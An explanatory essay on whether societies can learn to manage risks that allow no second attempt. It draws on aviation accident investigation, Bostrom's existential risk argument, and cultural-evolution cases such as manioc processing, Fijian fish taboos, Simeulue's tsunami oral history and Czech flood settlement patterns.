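# Can societies learn to manage risks that allow no repeated trials?

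## What does learning from failure require, and which risks rule it out?

Trial and error means acting, observing the result, correcting the action and repeating. Societies learned much of what they know about safety this way. Some boilers, bridges and aircraft failed, and people changed the designs or the rules. A one-shot risk does not allow trial and error, because its first full occurrence leaves nobody able to try again or causes damage beyond repair. The extreme example is an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects. Disaster researchers have long asked how a society could learn to manage such risks. The question has become practical with advanced AI, where people disagree about whether society can learn enough in time from the failures of weaker systems.

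Commercial flying is probably the best-known success of trial and error. Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight. Between 2018 and 2022, it was one in 13.7 million, according to a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported in MIT News's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

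Crashes contribute to this improvement through a formal investigation procedure, which ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes in its guide *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The country where an aircraft crashes opens an investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. A preliminary report should follow within 30 days and a final one within 12 months. The sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame. It is hard to say how much of the fall in deaths comes from this procedure, because the study measured the trend without separating its causes, and Barnett also points to better technology and extensive training.

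### The Comet crashes

Even in aviation, a single turn of the cycle can go badly. The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, describes three accidents that followed. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm six minutes out of Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard. Indian investigators blamed the storm, or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland made changes "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The changes addressed engine fire, failing turbine blades and metal fatigue in the wing, among other things, but not fatigue in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near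 Naples, killing 21.

Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. It split at the corner of a squarish window after about 3,060 cycles, including the 1,230 flights it had already made. De Havilland's own test fuselage had lasted 16,000 cycles. But the company had first pressurized that fuselage to twice its working pressure, well beyond what the rules required, and the strain had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than in any aircraft the airlines were flying. In 1956 British regulators began to require fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

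### Five conditions

The Comet story contains everything that trial and error needs, including what happens when one part is missing for a while.

1. **The failure is survivable.** Somebody must remain who can act again. None of the 99 people on the three Comets learned anything; the manufacturers and regulators did. "Survivable" therefore always means survivable for a particular learner.
2. **Someone notices it.** An airliner falling into the sea is hard to overlook. A slow poison or a hidden fault may go unnoticed for years.
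3. **It comes soon enough.** People must find out while they can still change course. The Comets began to fail after roughly 1,000 flights each, when de Havilland had delivered only a few. Had the fuselages lasted ten years, far more aircraft would have been flying with the same weakness.
4. **Its cause can be identified.** Between Elba and Naples this condition did not hold. Everyone knew that something was wrong, de Havilland corrected a great deal, and the next aircraft broke up anyway.
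5. **A similar situation will come again.** Otherwise there is nothing to apply the correction to. Airlines went on buying pressurised jets, so the lesson about window corners had a use.

These conditions are often only partly met. The political economist Charles Lindblom used the term *muddling through* for making policy in small steps and adjusting along the way. *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* argues that sparse, delayed, uncertain or incomplete feedback weakens a group's ability to learn this way. Feedback is also incomplete in aviation, where IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and only 19% in Africa. A crash without a published report meets the condition of survivability, since the industry carries on, but other airlines may never learn the cause.

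### Four kinds of failure

Set against the five conditions, failures fall into four rough cases.

| | Survivable? | Noticed? | Soon enough? | Cause identifiable? | Will it come again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent accidents | Yes, for the industry or society | Usually | Usually | Usually, with effort | Yes |
| Disasters that return once in generations | Yes, for the society | Yes | Often not | Sometimes | Yes, but mostly to people who never saw the last one |
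| Failures fatal to one group but visible to others | Only for the onlookers | If anyone is watching | Perhaps, for the onlookers | Often hard | Only if the onlookers face the same danger |
| Failures that end the process for everyone | No | Perhaps, but too late | No | Perhaps, to no use | No |

Long gaps between disasters make it hard to learn from them, because the feedback comes late and the lesson is easily forgotten. A town built on the slope of a volcano may not discover its mistake for two centuries, by which time it has a cathedral and a harbour there. The eruption teaches the survivors a good deal, but they need to pass the lesson on to people who will live their whole lives without any sign that it matters.

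The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a danger "local" and "terminal" when it would annihilate or irreversibly cripple one population but spare others. His example is a genocide that wipes out a people. This is a one-shot risk for the victims, but outsiders can still learn from what happened to them. Such vicarious learning is harder than learning from one's own mistakes, because the people who knew most about the failure are dead and onlookers can always decide that the victims were different from themselves.

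Extinction, the most obvious existential catastrophe, leaves nobody to learn from it. Bostrom also includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity's potential is permanently lost. Those survivors might notice the failure and correctly identify its cause, but they would have no chance to act differently.

Irreversibility, rarity and novelty are separate obstacles to learning from failure. A road death is irreversible for the victim, but road deaths are neither rare nor new, and traffic engineers learn from them all the time. The Comet airliner was new, and the FAA notes that there were no earlier accidents of its kind to learn from, but its crashes were not rare, and aviation survived them. An asteroid impact large enough to destroy the species would be irreversible and extremely rare, but not wholly new, since smaller impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a large one. The first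 atomic explosion, in 1945, was new, and some people feared beforehand that it might do irreversible harm by igniting the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to decide by what they know at the time.

It matters whether a risk is rare, new or irreversible because the remedies differ. If a risk is rare, people can keep longer records and pool them across countries. A new technology becomes familiar with use, and a cautious developer can start small. But after an irreversible failure, neither patience nor better records would allow a second attempt, so people could not use what they learned from one full failure to prevent another.

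### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom concluded from this that people have not evolved ways of handling existential risks, biologically or culturally. Their intuitions come from long experience with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, droughts, earthquakes, epidemics and wars, all of which humanity as a whole survived. Apart from comets and asteroids, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. The usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is therefore unworkable. Managing these risks instead requires foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had defended trial and error as a way of accepting small harms to prevent big ones, but Bostrom was writing about risks where the first error causes the big harm.

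Bostrom's argument contains two claims that need different kinds of support. The first, that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened, is true almost by definition. The second, that attitudes and institutions formed on survivable disasters will serve people badly when they face unsurvivable ones, is empirical. Bostrom states it with some care, writing that humanity "cannot necessarily rely" on what it has inherited and that its fear is "likely" out of proportion to the threat. He offers this as a plausible inference and does not test it. His list of familiar disasters also mixes kinds that people learn from in very different ways. Car accidents happen every day, while great plagues may come centuries apart, so a society that has learned to deal with car accidents may be hopeless at dealing with plagues.

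Bostrom also writes that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Nobody could learn from the existential catastrophe itself, but people may still be able to learn from lesser errors. Bostrom's footnote on meteor impacts gives an example, though he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent even in milder form.

### Learning how to learn

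A possible reply to Bostrom is that people have general methods, such as testing before use or having a second person check, which they can apply to a danger that has never occurred. The problem with this reply is where such methods come from. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) began his account of this with laboratory experiments in psychology. Someone who memorises one list of nonsense syllables after another gets quicker with each new list. Bateson called learning a single list *proto-learning* and the gain in speed from list to list *deutero-learning*, or learning to learn.

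Bateson thought that every living system needs habits. Adaptation requires trial and error, some trials must go wrong, and errors always do some harm. A creature that had to work out every problem from scratch would suffer that harm repeatedly, so organisms form habits that deal with whole classes of problems at once. A habit saves effort because the organism doesn't re-examine the premises behind it each time, but this also makes the habit rigid. He concluded that habits can deal successfully only with what is generally true or keeps repeating.

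The Comet fits this description well. Regulators had applied the same fatigue rules to pressurised and unpressurised aircraft because those rules had worked on the aircraft they knew. De Havilland tested its fuselage far beyond the legal requirement. This is usually good practice, but here it toughened the only specimen the company later tested for fatigue.

James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, applied Bateson's scheme to Bostrom's problem. Burton argued that an existential catastrophe blocks both ordinary trial and error and the learning to learn, or deutero-learning, that people build on it. Humanity would have to gain the benefits of deutero-learning without the first-order errors that normally produce it, which Burton called a problem of third-order learning.

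This seems too strong as a reading of Bateson. Learning to learn does depend on survivable errors somewhere, but they can involve a different danger or be made by other people. Bateson insisted that people also acquire such habits through personal example, language, technology and the rest of their culture. He wrote that supposing repeated experience is the only route would be like supposing that the only way to roast a pig is to burn the house down. So people do bring habits of caution, learned from less serious mistakes, to a one-shot risk, but they cannot use repeated trials to find out whether those habits fit it.

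### What could stand in for the missing failure

Burton also objects that sorting catastrophes into types and giving each a probability encourages people to picture them as single events that either happen or do not, and to neglect the processes that lead up to them. If a catastrophe develops through such processes, some of them may be visible beforehand.

A *precursor* is an event or fault that forms part of a path to a larger accident, such as the fatigue cracks at the window corners of Comets in service. A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. *Proxy learning* is learning about a disaster from a precursor, a near miss, a smaller accident, a test or a simulation. The water tank test was proxy learning that worked, but it took the crashes to prompt it. De Havilland's 16,000-cycle test was also a form of proxy learning, but it misled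 the company. The fuselage in that test cracked at a window corner too, and De Havilland saw no cause for concern because it planned to fly each Comet for only 10,000 cycles.

A lesson must also outlast the people who learned it. It can survive as a *safety norm*, a shared rule that reduces a danger and that people expect each other to follow. It can also survive through an *institution*, a lasting set of rules and roles that keeps such norms in force. The international system of crash investigation is one example.

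There is a small mathematical result on how far learning can go when some mistakes are beyond repair. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and rely on trying more or less everything. They studied a learner that cannot afford this. If *p*₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first round, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of getting through *T* rounds is the product

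*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T.

When one failure is fatal, good rounds cannot make up for a bad one, and small risks accumulate. A learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each of 1,000 rounds has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

Plaut and colleagues studied a learner that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and carry knowledge over between similar situations. They proved that, in general, the learner must keep asking at a steady rate forever or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the learner can also learn it when mistakes are fatal, and it needs to ask less and less often.

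Humanity has no one to learn from who has already been through an existential catastrophe. It does have near misses, precursors, smaller accidents, other people's disasters, tests and simulations. Can these reveal the danger and its cause early and convincingly enough for people to change what they do before the first full failure?

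## How do safety customs arise among people who do not understand the danger?

People have protected themselves from many dangers they could not explain. Long before anyone had heard of the vitamin niacin, Native American cooks treated maize with lye, ash or lime. This released the niacin in the maize and so prevented pellagra, the disease caused by a lack of it. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) gives this as an example of a custom that fits a local problem in ways its followers do not recognise. It explains such customs by *cultural evolution*, the change in shared practices and beliefs over time as people copy and keep some more than others.

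### Copying without understanding

Cultural evolution starts with variation. No two households cook, fish or build in the same way, because people forget steps, get lazy or try things out. Learners then choose whom to copy. In laboratory studies, both adults and children favour people who are skilled, successful or prestigious, meaning respected and listened to. Prestige is a useful guide when results are hard to judge. A young woman cannot tell whose children will be healthiest in ten years, but she can see whom other women ask for advice. People also tend to copy the majority, which cannot start a new custom but protects an established one from individual learners' changes. Over generations, the better variants become common and people add further improvements, gradually building up a practice that nobody designed.

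An invented example shows how slowly this can work and still succeed. Suppose that a tenth of households use a safer recipe, and that learners are 20% more likely to copy one of these households than any other because its members look healthier. The ratio of safe to unsafe households is 1 to 9 at the start, and each generation multiplies it by 1.2. After *n* generations it is

(1/9) × 1.2ⁿ.

The safer recipe reaches nine households in ten after about 24 generations, or 600 years, even if nobody knows what it does. But learners prefer the safer households only because people in the other households are visibly less healthy. If the unsafe recipe made nobody ill, the safer one would spread or disappear by chance.

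Henrich and Henrich describe a strategy in which children learn first from their families and change what they do only if others are doing something different and doing better. Most learners do this rather than search the whole village for the best person to copy, which would take more effort. Once a good practice is common, most families already have it and few people need to look further. Those few still matter, because a practice that passed only from parent to child would gradually pick up copying errors.

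Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that intelligence alone could not replace this process. They point to Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The men had set out with a large library and enough food for three years, but they all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered there in 1903–1904, he asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. Franklin's expedition is not a fair test of human ingenuity, because the sailors were starving and perhaps had lead poisoning, but they had two years to work out how to live there and a strong reason to try.

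### Manioc and reef fish

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil, partly because its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide and deter insects. Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, made manioc preparation the best-known example of a safety custom that people follow without understanding the danger. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them. This work takes about a quarter of their day. According to Henrich, societies in the Americas that have eaten bitter manioc for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

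Badly prepared manioc can cause vomiting and diarrhoea soon after a meal. It can also cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs, but only after years of eating roots that taste fine. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents the immediate sickness, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause the slow disease. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the purpose of processing manioc is to remove the bitter taste. She drops the steps that seem unnecessary, the food still tastes fine, and she has more time for her children. Her family falls ill years or decades later, when nobody has much reason to suspect the manioc.

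*Causal opacity* is the condition in which people follow a practice that works without knowing why. Henrich concludes that people did better when they trusted inherited practices over their own judgement, and that natural selection made them inclined to do so. He cites experiments in which children and adults watch someone open a puzzle box through a series of actions, some of them plainly useless. They copy the useless actions too, even when they are alone or have been told not to. They copy more of them when the demonstrator is older and more prestigious.

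In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, a post on a blog about cognition and culture, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin doubt that the Tukanoans need so much faith. The early, laborious steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. To find out whether the two-day wait affects the taste, they asked Darna Dufour, the researcher whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used. She replied that the wait improves fermentation, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and that people often remarked on how well a particular woman made her bread. She added that the last steps take time but little effort.

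Henrich's account answers a simpler form of the objection, that people could just go by bitterness, because the bitterness disappears before the danger does. It does not address the sour taste and the texture. Mercier and Morin concede, however, that the Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it. If so, people may have copied the waiting first and acquired the taste afterwards. Mercier and Morin propose giving both kinds of bread to people from various cultures to see which they prefer.

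Under either explanation, cooks did not need to know about cyanide. But if people waited because the bread tasted better, they were partly lucky that the tastier bread was also safer. With many dangers, the safer choice is not noticeably more pleasant.

A reader of the post brought up an outbreak of paralysis that the physician Hans Rosling investigated in 1981. The people there had always processed cassava for three days, and nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the harvest failed, the government offered record prices for processed cassava, and farmers sold everything they had. They came home so hungry that they ate raw roots from the fields. Mercier answered that this was a different population and that the poisoning seemed to be of the immediate kind, which people can more easily trace to its source. That reply is fair about the Tukanoans, but the outbreak still shows that customs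 that work well have a weakness, because the people who follow them never see the harm they prevent. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the related point that someone who has copied a technique without its reason may not know how to adapt it when the materials or the surroundings change.

Ciguatera, the most common fish poisoning in the tropics, comes from eating reef fish that contain toxins made by a microscopic organism. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predatory fish are usually the most dangerous. They can harm a foetus and can pass to a baby through breast milk. Henrich and Henrich studied three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where 58% of a random sample of adults had had fish poisoning at least once. They asked mothers about 17 kinds of food. Over 87% of the women said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and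 sea turtle, the five most toxic foods on the list, were taboo during pregnancy. Far fewer said this about most of the other foods.

Nearly all the women kept these taboos, so the researchers had no comparison group of women who ignored them. Instead, they compared each woman with herself at other times. They collected the reproductive histories of 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and asked when each woman had had fish poisoning.

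| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per year | Compared with the rest of adult life |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | – |
| Whole pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% lower |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% lower |

Henrich and Henrich summarise this as a 30% reduction in pregnancy and a 60% reduction during breastfeeding. Their pregnancy figure matches the last 28 weeks, which is the fairer comparison because many women feel too sick to eat fish in the first three months. The figures rely on memory, and pregnant women may also change their habits in other ways. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that they have not proved that the taboos caused the difference. They add that breastfeeding women need more food and report craving fish, which should raise the rate.

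How women learned the taboos fits the strategy of learning first from family and then from respected outsiders. Of 44 women who explained how they learned them, most named their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or wise women, whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine, birth and childcare. Fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience. A few people had a great deal of influence over what the next generation of mothers would eat. When the researchers asked everyone over the age of seven in two villages to name the wise women, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the next, while 111 people received none. Older women and those known for their knowledge of medicinal plants received more nominations.

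People who learn this way also adopt some rules that protect nobody. Some of the women avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Villagers see them as similar to moray eels, and Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had heard no clear rule about freshwater eels applied the moray rule to them. Consistent with this, the women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less often with the other women about the rest of the list. An unnecessary taboo on one kind of eel does little harm, so there is little pressure to drop it.

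The danger was easier to recognise in the Fijian case than in the manioc case. More than half the adults had been poisoned by fish, and the villagers had a name for the illness, so some of the feedback that shaped the taboo was probably quick and plain. Harm to a foetus is much harder to trace to a meal, so the taboo may also protect against something that no mother could observe.

### Does understanding grow as well?

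In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille studied this question in the laboratory. They gave students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, and the maximum was about 154. The students' understanding did not improve along the chain. When they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs, the average score was 4.6 out of ten for the first student and 4.5 for the fifth.

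In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels did not improve any faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass lies. Most of the theories dealt with only one of these factors or with neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory.

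A team in Lyon saw a problem with the test of understanding. The team's paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, reports that students could choose the first wheel, the second wheel or "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost roughly a third of the marks for reasons unrelated to their understanding. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option and ran the experiment again, and this time understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

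In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) reported a further version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. The wheels again got faster down the chains. Participants' written theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4, also improved from the first person in a chain to the fourth. Better theories correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the original kind of test correlated with neither the theories nor wheel speed. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

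The claim that understanding did not improve therefore looks weak, but the claim that designs can improve without *accurate* understanding is better supported. Many of the Lille students had incomplete or mistaken theories, and their chains still came close to the maximum. A review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, also argues that cumulative improvement requires only selective copying of successful solutions. In ordinary life, designs and understanding probably improve together, with people understanding parts of what they do and getting other parts wrong.

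The wheel is also an easy problem. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, points out that the task has a fixed best solution, which participants approach by adjusting what they already have. Hardening a spear's point in a fire, by contrast, improves it through a physical effect that the earlier design did not use. A wheel that failed to roll also hurt nobody, and every student saw an exact speed after each attempt, whereas a Tukanoan cook might wait twenty years for her result.

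### Dangers that return after generations

People eat manioc and fish every day, so villagers have many chances to notice that some households do better than others. But tsunamis and great floods may be a century apart. Between disasters, careless people do as well as careful ones, so a learner who copies successful people has no reason to prefer the careful ones.

On 4 January 1907 an earthquake and tsunami struck Simeulue, an island off the west coast of Sumatra. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026) puts the deaths at 50–70% of the population. The survivors told their children about the *smong*, the local word for a tsunami, and taught them to run to the hills immediately if there was a very big earthquake and the sea drew back.

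On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.2 struck less than 50 kilometres from Simeulue. *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that waves more than ten metres high reached Langi, in the north, less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. Waves in the more populous south averaged three metres and destroyed whole villages. Seven of the island's nearly 80,000 people died. A year later, the government had counted 129,775 dead and 38,786 missing in Aceh, the province that includes Simeulue. The same count gave 44 deaths for the island, but *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* explains that this probably includes people who died in another earthquake in March 2005.

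McAdoo and colleagues found that every survivor they interviewed on Simeulue knew the story. Sutton, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, later interviewed 58 islanders to find out how it had lasted. Sixty per cent mentioned their grandmothers, who told the story at bedtime and sang it in lullabies. Islanders also sang it as a lament at weddings and in everyday village life. Families added the names of relatives who had died or escaped. One man's grandmother repeated the story every Thursday evening when the family gathered to read the Koran, and as he grew up he became thoroughly bored with it. She died in 2002, and after the earthquake threw him to the ground two years later, he prayed for her forgiveness.

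The story could be useful even with some of its history wrong. Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* notes that it merged two 1907 earthquakes into one but kept the warning signs and the instruction. But the story had to be shared. PreventionWeb's *How a century old local story saved thousands of lives* tells of Almahdi, an islander who was away from home in 2004 and shouted to the people around him that a smong was coming. They did not know the word and did not run, and many of them died within the hour. On the island itself, a man who had moved there from Nias and heard the story only from neighbours went down to the shore to check whether it was true, and was convinced when he saw a large dark wave coming.

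It is hard to say how many lives the story saved. Sutton (2017), who visited the island, thinks it only partly explains why the islanders survived. They feel many earthquakes and seem to know which kind to fear, and they also credit Allah or the way the earthquake raised parts of the coast. Steep hills stand close behind the villages. The interviews took place more than a decade after the tsunami, and survivors may well have given their grandmothers too much credit. But the hills could help only people who ran to them at once, and almost everybody did. They ran again after the earthquake of March 2005, in the middle of the night.

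Other places had tsunamis but kept no such rule. Sutton notes that the 1907 tsunami also hit towns on the Sumatran mainland that the 2004 tsunami devastated. Sutton and colleagues add that Banda Aceh, the provincial capital, had its own word for a tsunami but no widely shared advice about what to do. Simeulue may once have been in the same position, since the word *smong* is older than 1907 and does not seem to have carried any instruction before then. *Ambiguous correlation of precisely dated coral detritus* tentatively matches old layers of sand on the island to tsunamis in 1861 and 1907. If the match is right, the islanders may have had no protective custom in 1907 despite a tsunami within living memory.

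The Czech lands offer a less hopeful case, with far more data. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 towns and villages and seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. They measured the height of each new settlement's centre above the nearest watercourse, and compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in the generations after it. People built on higher ground in the first 25 years after a flood, but returned to about the old height in the next 25. The researchers found no further change in the third and fourth generations.

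Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. People who had not seen one may have found the warnings ridiculous, or heard them without the fear that had made them memorable. A Strasbourg chronicler's account of the Rhine flood of 1343 fits this explanation. According to *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, he wrote that nobody then alive remembered or had ever heard of the river rising so high.

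The Czech result calls for caution. Fanta and colleagues used the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, as their test area and the rest of the country as a control, but new settlements moved uphill in both, and by more in the control area. They think the same floods struck much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without an unflooded region for comparison. The number of new settlements inside mapped flood zones also showed no significant overall difference between the periods before and after floods. Settlers who returned to the river may have remembered the floods and decided the site was worth the risk, because they needed water every day and the growing population was running out of safe land.

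### What kept the tsunami story alive

The largest difference between the two cases may be how much effort it took to follow the rule. On Simeulue, people could live on the coast, fish and farm as they liked, and they only had to run uphill after a very large earthquake. A Czech rule, had there been one, would have meant carrying water up a slope every day because of a flood that might come in a hundred years, so each generation would have had a reason to drop it.

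Earthquakes also gave islanders a sign to act on and frequent occasions to tell the story. A Czech family choosing a building site in dry weather had no comparable prompt. The islanders could also follow their instruction without further information, whereas "build higher" is of limited use to people who don't know how high the water came. Fanta and colleagues suggest that people understood the need to build above the river but had lost the information about where the flood zone ended. And on Simeulue each listener could obey the rule alone, while landowners and political authorities often had a say in where a Czech village was built, whatever its older residents thought.

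Repetition by trusted people probably mattered too, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Sutton and colleagues mention old tsunami warning markers in Japan that people ignored, and the Indonesian volcano Merapi, where traditional knowledge may have made people less willing to evacuate. A tradition can preserve bad advice as faithfully as good advice if nothing happens to show which it is.

Simeulue is also only one island, and it became famous because its custom worked. With one success and no count of similar islands where the story died out, nobody can say which of these differences was decisive. The story also didn't have to last very long. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* cites an estimate that memories passed on by word of mouth within families last some 80 to 100 years, and the second tsunami came after 97. One of the older islanders interviewed for that study had heard about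 1907 from a grandfather who had lived through it. If the second tsunami had come in 2104 instead, the lullabies might still have been in use, or they might have been forgotten, as the Czech floods were.

These customs could arise without anybody understanding cyanide, fish toxins or the movement of the sea floor, but only because some people were harmed and others survived. Manioc recipes and fish taboos could improve because some households suffered more than others and learners could see, at least roughly, whom to copy. Selection among whole societies would also need casualties and survivors, on a larger scale. On Simeulue, the wave killed half the population or more, and the survivors made the rule. If it had killed everyone, the next settlers would have had no rule to inherit.

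A group may survive a disaster but still lose essential skills if the people who know them die. Boyd and colleagues describe an epidemic in the 1820s that seems to have killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but did not know how to make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, and their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make them.

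## Can cultural evolution work when the whole world is a single trial?

The Polar Inuit got their kayaks back because another group of Inuit still knew how to build them. Societies can learn from each other like this, but a custom that keeps a society alive may also become more common because neighbours without it disappear. *Cultural group selection* is the spread of customs through competition among groups, whether the losing groups die out, copy the winners or lose members to them.

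Cultural group selection requires groups that remain different from one another. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, explains why groups can keep different customs more easily than different genes. Migrants bring their genes with them, so neighbouring groups tend to become genetically alike. But migrants may adopt the customs of their new group, because they copy the majority or because others punish rule-breakers. Groups can then exchange members and still keep different customs.

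How a custom spreads depends partly on whether outsiders can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with rival gangs of lobster fishers. If one gang's boats carry antennas, neighbouring gangs can see that it uses radios and may adopt them too. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it could still spread if gangs without one tend to fail. Protection against a rare disaster resembles the bookkeeping, since outsiders may notice only the burden it imposes.

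### From a thousand societies to one

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which nobody copies, migrates or understands the danger. Out of 1,000 separate societies, 100 are careful and never destroy themselves. The other 900 are careless, and each has a 5% chance of destroying itself in any generation. The ratio of careful to careless societies is 1 to 9 at the start. After *n* generations it is

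(1/9) × (1/0.95)ⁿ.

Careful societies make up half of the survivors after about 43 generations, or roughly 1,100 years. By then about 800 careless societies have destroyed themselves, and a hundred or so remain. The careful have become a larger share of the survivors without any society learning anything.

Care usually costs something. If it slows a society's growth by a fraction *c* in each generation, the ratio of people in careful societies to people in careless ones is

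(1/9) × ((1 − *c*)/0.95)ⁿ.

| Cost of care per generation | The ratio multiplies each generation by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.053 | The careful reach half after about 43 generations |
| 2% of growth | 1.032 | The careful reach half after about 71 generations |
| 6% of growth | 0.989 | The careless gain share despite the danger |

Careless societies as a group outgrow careful ones when care reduces growth by more than the risk it removes, which here is 5% per generation. Even then, any particular careless society has an 89% chance of destroying itself within 43 generations, but the survivors grow fast enough to more than offset the losses.

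Learning by extinction has another drawback, because frequent extinctions reduce the variety that selection needs. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* describes a simulation of small Stone Age groups whose customs made no difference to survival. When local groups died out often, there was less cultural diversity and culture accumulated more slowly.

If there were a single careless society instead of the thousand, it would have an 11% chance of lasting 43 generations. Surviving would not make it any more careful, and if it died out, there would be no careful neighbour to move into the empty land. Selection could not work because careful and careless societies would never exist side by side.

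The world has many societies, but some dangers would cross borders. Suppose there are ten societies, nine of them careless, and any one failure destroys all ten. They have a 63% chance of surviving one generation and about a 1% chance of surviving ten. The careful society dies with the others, so its care gives it no advantage. If care also reduces growth by 2%, the careful society loses share in every generation until the catastrophe, so selection favors the careless societies.

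### Larger groups and heavier exploitation

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, find a similar difficulty in the history of how people have used the environment. Groups that found better ways to hunt, farm or extract energy grew and spread. Larger groups accumulated improvements faster, which brought in more resources and allowed more growth, a process Waring and colleagues call a ratchet. The largest city had about 1,000 people when farming began, a million at the start of the industrial revolution and about 25 million today.

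Societies tend to develop the means to exploit a resource before they make rules to protect it. People build whaling ships, the whales decline, and then governments negotiate limits. A society can pass a continent-wide air quality law only once it governs a continent. The University of Maine's *Evolution might stop humans from solving climate change, says new study* gives the example of acid rain. In 1990, the United States regulated the emissions responsible, after they had acidified many bodies of water in the Northeast. This was ordinary trial and error, which worked because the country could survive acid rain.

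Selection could produce good rules for managing a planet only if many societies each had a planet of their own, so that the well-managed ones could outlast the others. But Waring and colleagues write that "we have only one patch". Meanwhile, selection continues among nations and companies, and favours whatever helps them compete. In the worst case, competition over shared resources would produce ever more aggressive societies and eventually war between them. Waring and colleagues say they lack the evidence to judge how realistic this is, and they do not think extinction is close.

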